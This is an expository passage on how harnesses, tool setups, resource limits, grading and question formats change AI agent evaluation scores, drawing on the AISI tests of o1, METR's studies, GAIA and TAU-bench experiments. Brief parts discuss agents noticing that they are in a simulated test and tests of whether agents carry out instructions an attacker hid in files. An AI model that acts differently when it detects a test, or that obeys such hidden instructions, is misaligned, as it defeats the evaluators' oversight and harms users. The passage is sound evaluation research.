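US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also tested a version of o1 before its release. US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and UK AISI is now called the AI Security Institute. Each ran its own tests, but both used the same simple kind of harness.

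The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They ran development tasks, made repairs based on the results, and then ran the full set of tests. They repeated this process because some faults remained. An evaluator with time for only one round would have published the worse results from the first full run.

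For cybersecurity, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and fixed bugs in some of them. The agent had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. For machine learning, US AISI used nine tasks from the MLAgentBench benchmark and gave the agent more guidance. It expanded the instructions, provided a script to check the format of the agent's answer, and made the submit tool return an error until the agent had used 25 messages or 30 minutes of computing time. This last change addresses one of the failures METR considers spurious, in which the agent stops early with most of its budget left.

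UK AISI used 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them private, and adjusted its agent on separate challenges in the same format. It used a second agent for software and reasoning tasks, many of them adapted from METR's. UK AISI ran the development tasks for this second agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It fixed the errors that stopped tasks from working but did not tune the agent further to raise scores. Even with the repairs for o1, the agent may have suited those two models better than it suited o1.

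The results were mixed. The table compares o1 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each cyber score is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, and the other scores are averages over single attempts.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cybench | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, technical non-expert level | UK | 79% | 90% |
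| Cyber, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |

The apprentice score for o1 is uncertain because the report's summary gives 46% and its detailed results give 36%. The institutes used different tasks as well as different agents, and many of the gaps are within the margin of error. So it's impossible to tell whether the harness, the tasks or chance explains why o1 led on the American cyber test and trailed on the British one.

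Some signs suggest that problems with tools were still lowering o1's scores. In the Bugged Tools tasks, the agent has to use external tools that may give wrong results, and report any fault. On single attempts, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview and 72% for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would be odd if o1 were really three times worse than its predecessor at spotting a faulty tool. It seems more likely that this version of o1 still handled tools badly in that harness, though the institutes did not establish the cause.

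The limit on messages may also have lowered o1's scores. On Cybench, o1 kept solving challenges late in its attempts, after the other models had mostly stopped making progress. US AISI and UK AISI spent far less on each task than hiring a person to do it would cost, and warned that the results might understate what users could achieve with more time or more attempts.

The institutes also wrote that their comparisons could not reliably rank the models' capabilities. A harness may suit one model better than another for reasons unrelated to ability, and the institutes mostly gave each model the same number of attempts and messages without adjusting for cost. The published error bars account for chance and the selection of tasks, but not for the design of the agent.

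UK AISI added that it could not assess o1's ceiling in cybersecurity because it had tested only one kind of agent and had not specialized that agent for particular tasks. So even after two rounds of repairs, the two government institutes running the joint test made no claim about o1's ceiling and no firm claim about its rank.

### Making elicitation less of a craft

UK AISI's Science of Evaluations team later spent two months standardizing how the institute's researchers run elicitation experiments. AISI described the existing methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models or tasks, which fits the experience with o1.

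Under the resulting checklist, researchers choose a suitable baseline, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a small pilot before the main experiment. They must also keep test answers from leaking into development, fix egregious failures, check that the model has the right tools, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

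A baseline matters because a tailored score alone is little evidence of how much the tailoring helped. METR could say that its work on o1 had made a large difference only because it had also run o1 in the baseline harness. Records of failed techniques also help evaluators interpret a score. If ten serious attempts to raise a score have failed, it is better evidence of a ceiling than if nobody had tried.

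The checklist can't replace knowledge of the model. A researcher can follow every step and still not know that the developer trained the model to expect a different tool format. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms and has a working group to develop them.

### Several institutes run the same tests

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise on testing agents that the international network of AI safety institutes ran in 2025. UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore's institute led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants were more interested in what affects a measurement than in the models, which they did not name.

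UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests on two open models, E and F, using Cybench and an easier set of 79 challenges called Intercode. They started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python and shell commands, and then each changed different settings. This design shows how much the settings matter, but not how far the scores would have differed if each institute had built its own harness from scratch, as the US and UK institutes had partly done for o1.

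Most of the changes made little difference. Prompts that told the models to reason step by step, a standard elicitation technique, did not help. On Intercode, E's average score was 67.5% with the ordinary prompt and about 62% with either of two more elaborate ones. Doubling E's token limit on Cybench had almost no effect, although E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. E often used its tokens to repeat an idea that had already failed.

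The finding about tokens depends on which models are tested. UK AISI later found that newer agents can do much more with larger token budgets. An institute that kept 2.5 million tokens as its standard would have badly underestimated these agents, so Seah and colleagues recommend checking the useful budget on a comparable model before each round of tests.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. In the detailed analysis, E did worse at high temperatures and F hardly changed, though the summary of findings reverses the two. Only F had other settings that limited its randomness, so running both models at the same temperature did not put them under the same conditions. Seah and colleagues suggest finding good settings for each model in a quick trial. This helps measure the best each model can do, but a strict comparison needs identical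 settings.

The institutes also removed either the Python tool or the shell tools, while the prompt still listed both. The models ran Python from the shell, or shell commands from Python. Scores fell only slightly, but the models used far more tokens. On Intercode without the Python tool, E used 13 times as many as before and F used 120 times as many. With a tight token budget, these workarounds might have failed, and the failures would have looked like a lack of ability.

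Seah and colleagues also found many faults in the test environments. In Intercode, a keyword search turned up signs of faults in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's, though a match doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure. One task told the agent to read a file called encrypt.txt when its real name was encrypt.py, and this caused four failures in ten attempts. In another, the agent couldn't download a file that an ordinary web browser could reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. METR would class these as task or infrastructure bugs and have the evaluator repair them. A better model might have found a way around some of the faults.

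### When a broken tool looks like caution

In the other part of the exercise, the institutes translated about 150 tasks and their tools into eight languages. Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform and sent the results to the other institutes, whose staff judged whether each agent had behaved safely. France and Korea also ran their own variations.

Some of the translated tools broke, for example when a name changed in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up. Other tools were unrealistic from the start. Agents kept using search terms that work on GitHub, the code-sharing site, but the simulated GitHub search tool did not understand them. Poor simulations can also contribute to evaluation awareness. In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to notice that it was in a simulation.

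Canada's institute, which analyzed the results in Farsi, noticed that the agents were less likely in Farsi than in English to carry out instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file or web page. The agents also failed to operate their tools much more often in Farsi. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were less able to do the harmful task, not more cautious, and predicted that they would become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

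A bad setup can distort a test of behavior as well as a test of ability. If a tool breaks halfway through a fraud, the agent does less harm during the test, and a careless evaluator could credit it with restraint. The exercise reduced this risk by counting partly completed harmful tasks as failures and setting aside attempts that technical faults made impossible to judge.

Catching problems like these required native speakers. The automated judges were language models, and their verdicts differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The institutes of Singapore and Korea have since jointly tested agents on 12 routine office and web tasks in a follow-up, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

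### Independence, time and knowledge

METR and the two institutes used their independence well with o1. None of them was selling the model, and they published plain warnings about their own scores. A developer might have reported that o1 was no better than its rivals on most tests and left out the doubts about whether it could do better.

But an independent evaluator depends on others for access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that evaluators are independent only if they are free to judge and publish, can run and repeat tests in practice, and have the means to continue over time. An evaluator with ten days of access may be completely free to publish but still unable to find out what it needs to know.

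The joint exercises show that this can also happen among public institutes. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks and tools for the 2025 exercise, but there is no record that it ran any models, and others provided the scoring system. Canada has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises, so the division doesn't simply follow national wealth. The records may be incomplete, and an institute may have chosen its role. Still, people who know a language or a local kind of fraud are well placed to notice a bad result, and they can investigate it much better if they are able to change the harness and rerun the test.

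An evaluator's lack of knowledge about a model is easier to fix than a lack of time. A developer can tell an evaluator which tool format the model expects, or warn that an early version makes formatting mistakes, without seeing the test tasks or influencing the scoring. Such advice would have saved o1's evaluators some of their short access period, though they would still have needed to check it.

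Outside evaluators were still having this trouble in 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers dropped OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex after an early trial because it could not use their harness effectively, and ran their main experiments with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They later tried GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but spent less time on that setup. A bug in their main harness also forced them to reset sessions, and the agent lost some of its context each time. They expected developers' harnesses to be more reliable. METR has examined this question by comparing its own harnesses with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

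When there isn't enough time to find the best a model can do, an evaluator can add a safety margin to the measured score. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that any margin they use is large enough to cover what better elicitation might achieve. For o1, the margin on the baseline result would have had to allow for tasks about twice as long just to cover the gain from METR's own tailoring. A larger margin might have been needed, because METR had not shown that its tailored harness was the best anyone could build.

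## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

METR's two scores for o1 suggest that a better harness can double the length of task a model completes, but o1 is only one model. Researchers can find out how much harnesses usually matter by giving the same tasks to the same models and changing only the harness. Results so far range from no detectable effect to a difference of more than 50 percentage points.

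### Three harnesses on GAIA

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require them to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts per question. Starace registered the predictions before collecting any data.

The first harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. The second gave the model three roles. A planner listed the next steps, an actor carried them out, and a rater accepted the answer or sent it back. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then followed it from a fresh prompt.

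Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. A software defect accounts for 314 of the other 348. Partway through, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's own library for developers did not recognize, and some attempts ended early as a result. This happened only to Claude models, and never in the simple loop, which used a different tool to reach the web. These are the Level 2 scores without the runs that hit the defect:

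| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

A different model led in each harness, though the top scores are close enough that their exact order could be due to chance. Opus 4.7 scored 21 points below GPT-5.5 in the simple loop and 6 points above it in the three-role harness. Gemini got its best score in the plan-first harness, and Haiku got its worst there.

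Opus 4.7's scores span 28 points, the widest range in the experiment, but that figure depends on how one counts the attempts that hit the defect. In the three-role harness, Opus made 258 attempts, of which 180 succeeded and 43 hit the defect. Counting those 43 as failures lowers its score there to 70% and the range to 14 points. Counting them as successes raises the score to 86% and the range to 31 points. The table leaves them out, which assumes they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. That may be too generous, because attempts that ran into trouble on the web may have involved harder questions.

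Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. At Level 1 this held for the three Claude models, with ranges of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the ranges were 26, 22 and 28, so the strongest Claude model depended on the harness at least as much as the weakest.

However, the simple loop gave the model a web browser that it had to operate page by page, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points therefore reflect the tools as well as the structure of the harness. Between the two harnesses with identical tools, the difference at Level 2 is 26 points for Haiku, about 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the pattern Starace predicted. The prediction failed on the measure Starace had registered, but that may be due more to the browser than to planning.

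The different tools also make the models' behavior hard to interpret. At Level 2, models made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt in the simple loop, 9 in the three-role harness and 6 in the plan-first one. When a tool call failed partway through, they still reached the right answer 38% of the time in the simple loop, 57% in the three-role harness and 51% in the plan-first one. A rater or a written plan might help a model recover from an error, but a hard-to-use browser could also cause more errors and make them harder to recover from.

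Another weakness is that Starace switched off private reasoning for every model, because its cost had been hard to predict in a pilot. A model that can reason before it acts may gain less from a harness that makes it write a plan. With reasoning off, the experiment also could not test retained reasoning, one of the two settings behind the large differences on ARC-AGI-3.

The range between the best and worst of three harnesses also exaggerates small effects, because it can never be negative and chance alone will produce some gap. GPT-5.5 had a 6-point range at Level 2, but no two harnesses differed by a statistically significant amount.

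### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex than an outside evaluator can put into a general harness. In February 2026, METR tested whether its time horizon estimates were too low because it did not use these products. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with those from its own harnesses.

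METR's own harness for Opus 4.5 was a ReAct loop like the one in the GAIA experiment. Its harness for GPT-5 was Triframe, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a further group rates the proposals. Codex is close to a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search code or plan. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's harnesses.

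METR compared the time horizons by bootstrapping, which shows how much a result depends on the particular tasks in a test. In the simplest version, a computer draws 100 tasks at random from a test of 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear two or three times and others not at all. The tester calculates both time horizons from this sample, notes which is longer, and repeats the process many times. If one harness is clearly better, it has the longer time horizon in almost every sample.

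Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans toward METR's harness, but a significant difference would usually require a figure below 2.5%. These percentages show how consistently one harness won but don't measure the size of the difference. Time horizons are imprecise, so METR could have missed a modest advantage for either side.

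METR looked for faults that might have held the products back. It read transcripts of tasks on which the products had done much worse than its own harnesses, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs. It also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

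METR was not surprised that the products gained so little, because people using them often check in on the work, whereas METR's tests run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report that offered to do more, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, it spent most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results. A person watching could have caught these mistakes in seconds. METR's tasks also differ somewhat from the work people usually give these products.

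The comparison does not show that harnesses are interchangeable. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with whichever of its own two harnesses worked better for that model. METR might also have found a larger effect with GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, though it doubted that using this version would more than double the time horizon.

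### Coding tests and the computers they run on

Epoch AI found larger differences on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Epoch AI concluded that the harness mattered more than any other part of the benchmark's setup, especially for weaker models.

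GPT-5 was also one of the models in METR's test, where Codex made no clear difference. The two findings are compatible because "up to 11 points" is the largest difference Epoch AI found between harnesses, while METR compared two harnesses already known to work well. The two studies also used different tasks.

A score can change even when the harness stays the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that changed only the computing resources. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran one Claude model at six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

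At the strict setting, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, such as the system stopping a task after a brief spike in memory use. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Above three times, the score rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The extra resources had started to help the agent solve tasks, for example by letting it install large libraries or run memory-intensive tests.

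A strict memory limit can favor one model over another. In one statistical task, some models first install standard data-science libraries, and under such a limit they run out of memory before writing any code of their own. Others do the mathematics with Python's built-in functions and need far less memory. On SWE-bench, which needs fewer resources, giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched.

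### Do rankings survive a change of harness?

Evaluators could accept large changes in scores if the models' ranking stayed the same. The best public data on whether rankings change come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, using shared evaluation software to prevent common bugs. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, and the team published all the logs. The leaderboard has since grown, and for most benchmarks it includes both a general harness and one written for that benchmark.

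Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used these data to compare how 18 models performed in different harnesses. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialized harness made models both more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a specialized harness helped some models and hurt others. Rankings changed substantially on most of the benchmarks but stayed largely the same on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. That comparison was with the leaderboard's general harness, which may have been weaker than METR's.

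Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from some of the same data and a large set of Terminal-Bench results. Ndzomga examined whether a shorter test could replace a full benchmark, even for agents whose harness was absent from the data used to choose the tasks. With the best method of choosing tasks, the shorter test put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but it was much worse at predicting their scores. It explained 90% of the variation in scores when the data included other agents with the same harness, and 65% when the harness was new.

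Rank order holds up better than absolute scores, but Ndzomga ranked agents, each a combination of a model and a harness. The short test and the full test both used the new harness, so the result shows that a few tasks can reproduce the ranking from many, not that models keep their order when the harness changes.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, whose estimates of agreement across harnesses appeared earlier, separates these two questions. It rates the reliability of a ranking from 0 to 1. Rankings of particular model-and-harness combinations score between 0.94 and 0.99 on the leaderboard's benchmarks, while rankings of the models themselves score between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding tasks hardly helps with the second kind of ranking. Even with an unlimited number of similar tasks, its reliability could not exceed

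V(model) / (V(model) + V(fit) / n)

V(model) measures how much the models differ regardless of harness, V(fit) measures how much some models gain or lose from particular harnesses, and n is the number of harnesses. If V(model) and V(fit) are equal, reliability can reach at most 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. On the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

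### A 13-point gap that came from the grader

All three analyses include data from TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. On tasks that involve the booking database, the nine models that ran in both harnesses scored 13 points lower in the leaderboard's general harness than in the one written for the benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced this gap to the grading.

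The benchmark grades a conversation only if the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general harness usually sent one closing message and quit. Unless the agent had already handed the customer to a human, the conversation was then graded only if the simulated customer replied with the stop signal. It usually did not, and the leaderboard recorded those ungraded conversations as zeros. The benchmark graded only 51% of the general harness's conversations, compared with 98% of the specialized harness's.

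Liu graded the rest from the saved logs. The general harness's average rose from 30% to 43%, and the two harnesses tied. Much of the increase came from tasks that only required the agent to look something up. The benchmark passes these if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. But the score also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change to a booking, and the agent had made the required change in every newly passed conversation of this type.

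The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning, but they left the old scores in place. Researchers who used those scores may have mistaken part of the grading error for an effect of the harness. Liu also found that the leaderboard had doubled the cost of some runs. This doubling affects price comparisons but is far too small to explain the largest differences Gundlach and colleagues reported, where one harness was about 100 times cheaper than another at the same accuracy.

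### Models that rewrite their own harness

In the experiments so far, people wrote the harnesses. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had the models under test write their own. Each model started with a 49-line program that could do little more than run commands. It attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete records and scores, and edited the program however it chose. After five rounds, each with new tasks, Xu tested each final harness on tasks that had not been used in any round.

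The table compares the average scores of two OpenAI models in the starting harness, in Codex, and in the harness each model wrote for itself. Sol's score in its own harness is an average over three repetitions of the whole process.

| Model | Starting harness | Codex | Model's own harness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 54.8% | 37.2% |
| Sol's lead | 9.2 points | 4.8 points | 23.4 points |

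When the models adapted themselves, Sol matched the work of OpenAI's engineers, while Luna, the weaker model, lowered its own performance. The gap between the models therefore depends heavily on who does the adaptation. A company that wanted to show a large lead for its stronger model could get the largest figure by letting both models adapt themselves.

Both models' harnesses deleted old messages when the conversation grew too long. In tasks with a simulated user, Luna's harness often deleted the user's request too, and Luna kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. After reading the records, Luna attributed these long runs to repeated useless attempts. It cut the history its harness kept, in steps, from 480,000 characters to 48,000, which made the problem worse.

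Xu also tested Sol's harness on five benchmarks that Sol had not used in developing it. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a large collection of documents, the score rose from 34% with the starting harness to 90%. A broad search could print tens of millions of characters, far more than the model could take in, and this crashed the starting harness. Sol's harness cut long outputs short, and with it the model solved 57 of the 65 tasks on which the starting harness had crashed for this reason. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

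The process did not check whether an edit improved the harness. In two further rounds on new kinds of task, Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks in another benchmark, GAIA2, impossible to complete, and its GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38%.

*Self-Harness* avoids some of this damage by testing each proposed edit and rejecting any that lowers the score. Its three open models gained between 14 and 21 points on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. The models never saw the records of those tasks, but the scores on them helped determine which edits were kept, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

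### Why the effects differ so much

The gain from fixing a fault is roughly the share of attempts that run into it, multiplied by the model's success rate on those attempts after the fix. Truncating long outputs helped a lot on BrowseComp-Plus because crashes were common and Sol could solve most of the affected tasks. In Anthropic's test, raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount also prevented crashes, but these were rarer and most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway.

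This helps to explain why a harness change can raise the score by 56 points on one benchmark and barely affect it on another. A harness that already handles long outputs, slow commands and full context windows has few common faults left to fix. Claude Code, Codex and METR's harnesses have probably all reached that point for METR's tasks, and more elaborate planning added little.

Models also differ in how well they can compensate for a poor harness. A strong model may work around a missing tool or write good notes, so the fault lowers its score less. But if it can't get around the fault, its score can fall further than a weaker model's, because it could have solved more of the affected tasks. That may be why researchers disagree about which models depend most on the harness. Epoch AI saw larger effects in weaker models, and Codex helped Luna more than Sol, but Opus 4.7 had the widest range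 on GAIA.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers choose and report comparisons. The difference between the best and worst of many harnesses is usually larger than the difference between two good ones. Small experiments also produce large differences by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of three models. With 15 tasks for each combination of model and harness, a difference of 0.267 is four tasks, which was not statistically significant.

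### Using a standardized harness

Before finalizing the design of a standardized harness, an evaluator can remove faults that would spoil any model's results, such as crashes on long outputs and conversations that never reach the grader. Comparing the number of attempts with the number the grader scored takes little effort and would have exposed the airline error.

These repairs do not make the harness neutral. To rank models by ability, an evaluator needs to run all of them in several harnesses and see whether the order stays the same. Spending the whole budget on more tasks in one harness gives a precise ranking of how well the models work there, which is mainly useful to someone who plans to use that harness.

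In a dangerous-capability test, each model's best result matters more than its average. Suppose GAIA were such a test and the danger threshold were 80% at Level 2. If evaluators used only the simple loop, all five models would fall below the threshold and be judged safe. With the other two harnesses, excluding the runs that hit the defect, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 would all cross it. Taking the highest of several scores favors lucky results, so the evaluator should rerun the best harness and use the new score.

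This costs more, and a shorter test can save money only for some purposes. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked agents well, but Ndzomga warns against using the method for claims about absolute capability. It could help an evaluator compare several models in several harnesses, but the evaluator could not safely use it to show that any of them was below a danger threshold.

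## Question and answer formats

Even a multiple-choice question, which needs no tools and only one reply, requires some adaptation. Someone has to word the prompt, lay out the options, and work out from the reply which option the model chose. These decisions can change a score as much as a new harness can.

### Two faults from 2023

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a collection of tests for many companies' models. Anthropic gave HELM's developers access to Claude. It had trained Claude on conversations with one label before the person's words and another before the model's. HELM's developers left the labels out because they wanted to prompt every company's models in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic replies without the labels, so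 HELM's results were misleading.

Anthropic noticed the problem because it used the labels in its own tests. Only HELM's developers could fix it, since they controlled the prompts, but they had a reason not to change them. Anthropic did not say how many points Claude lost, so the severity of the problem is hard to judge.

The second case concerns MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, included it in a public ranking, where Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far below the figure Meta had published. Users of the ranking noticed. In the discussion *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one of them reported getting roughly Meta's figure with HELM's version of the test. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* then compared three versions, including the one behind its ranking, which came from a software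 library by the nonprofit EleutherAI:

| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | EleutherAI library |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The versions used slightly different prompts and also scored answers differently. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The original code compared only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's answer. HELM had the model write its answer and compared that with the correct letter. In Hugging Face's example, the model ranks the correct letter above the other three but is most likely to write "Zygote", so the original code would mark it right and HELM would mark it wrong.

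The EleutherAI library compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and text. This can put long answers at a disadvantage. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.5^4, or about 6%, and an eight-token answer has a probability of 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. An evaluator has to decide whether to correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which would give these two answers equal scores.

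LLaMA-65B scored about 8 points higher than Falcon-40B with the original code but 4 points lower with the library. GPT-NeoX-20B did little better than guessing when it had to choose a letter, but scored 7 points higher when the library compared whole answers. It may have been able to identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters.

Volunteers on the EleutherAI library fixed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model in the ranking. Members of the LLaMA team helped by answering questions. In both cases, someone noticed the fault because they had another result to compare with, which may not exist for a new model on a private test.

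### The same item in two forms

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave 2,617 test items to six models in four configurations, which produced 62,808 responses. The analysis used 60,112 of these, and most of the excluded responses came from the wrong version of Gemini.

The items test behavior more than ability. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. These three sets are multiple choice. The fourth tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

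In the first configuration, the model received the item directly. In the second, it ran in a ReAct loop with a few simple tools. In the third, another copy of the model criticized the answer, and the first copy could revise it. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the item into sub-questions, answered each separately, and combined the results.

On average across the four sets, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% in the ReAct loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. "Safe" means something different in each set, so the averages are only a rough guide. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, where map-reduce lowered the score from 83.5% to 64.2%.

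Map-reduce hid the answer options from the calls that handled the sub-questions, so Gringras ran a separate experiment on format. It gave five of the six models 220 items, each as both a multiple-choice question and an open question. The experiment added two tests that do not measure safety, MMLU and a short set of facts about AI.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
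| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Each item was tested in multiple-choice and open form, both directly and in a simple harness that asked the model the whole question three times and used a fourth call to combine the answers. With multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 responses were safe or correct both with and without the harness. With open questions, 843 were safe or correct without it and 837 with it. The harness changed the overall score by about half a point at most, while the question format changed scores by 5 to 20 points on the three safety tests.

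This harness never split a question, so the result does not show that harnesses stop mattering once the format is fixed. In the main experiment, the critic lowered accuracy on BBQ questions with a clear answer from 84.9% to 67.9%, and losing answer options does not explain the drop. In a further experiment that kept the number of calls the same, neutral instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points, but instructions to look aggressively for bias lowered it by 2 to 22 points, depending on the model. Models told to look for bias answered "unknown" more often, even when the passage contained the answer.

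Some of the difference between formats may come from the marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open ones. An AI audit of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient marks, but no person marked the answers blind.

Gringras suggests that multiple choice makes sycophancy worse by showing the model an answer that would please the user. With an open question, the model must write its own answer and may be less drawn to the agreeable one. On MMLU, the options probably help the model recognize an answer it could not recall. Some questions also make no sense without their options, and removing three such items from the 50 cut the gap in the direct arrangement from 8.8 points to 6.0.

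### How a harness loses the options

To trace the answer options, Gringras recorded the text sent at each step of 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions contained recognizable option labels, but only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions did. The final call received the original question with its options, along with answers from calls that had not received the options.

Suppose a question asks what happens if you swallow chewing gum, and one option is that it passes through the body. The harness might split this into sub-questions about what gum is made of and how digestion works. Both answers could be accurate but do little to help the final call choose between the options.

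Gringras then added the options to every sub-question, with a note telling the model to consider them, and tested five models on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 91% of its loss, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4 Maverick.

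Lost options therefore seem to explain much of the drop for some models, but the added note also changed the prompt, which may itself have helped. Someone who saw only the ordinary map-reduce scores could easily have concluded that splitting up a task makes a model less truthful.

### Reading the reply

Even when the prompt lists the options, the marking program has to find the model's choice in the reply, a step called answer extraction. Llama 4 often discusses several options before giving its answer, so a program that takes the first one it finds may mark an option the model only mentioned in passing. In one configuration, taking the last answer instead raised Llama 4's BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%.

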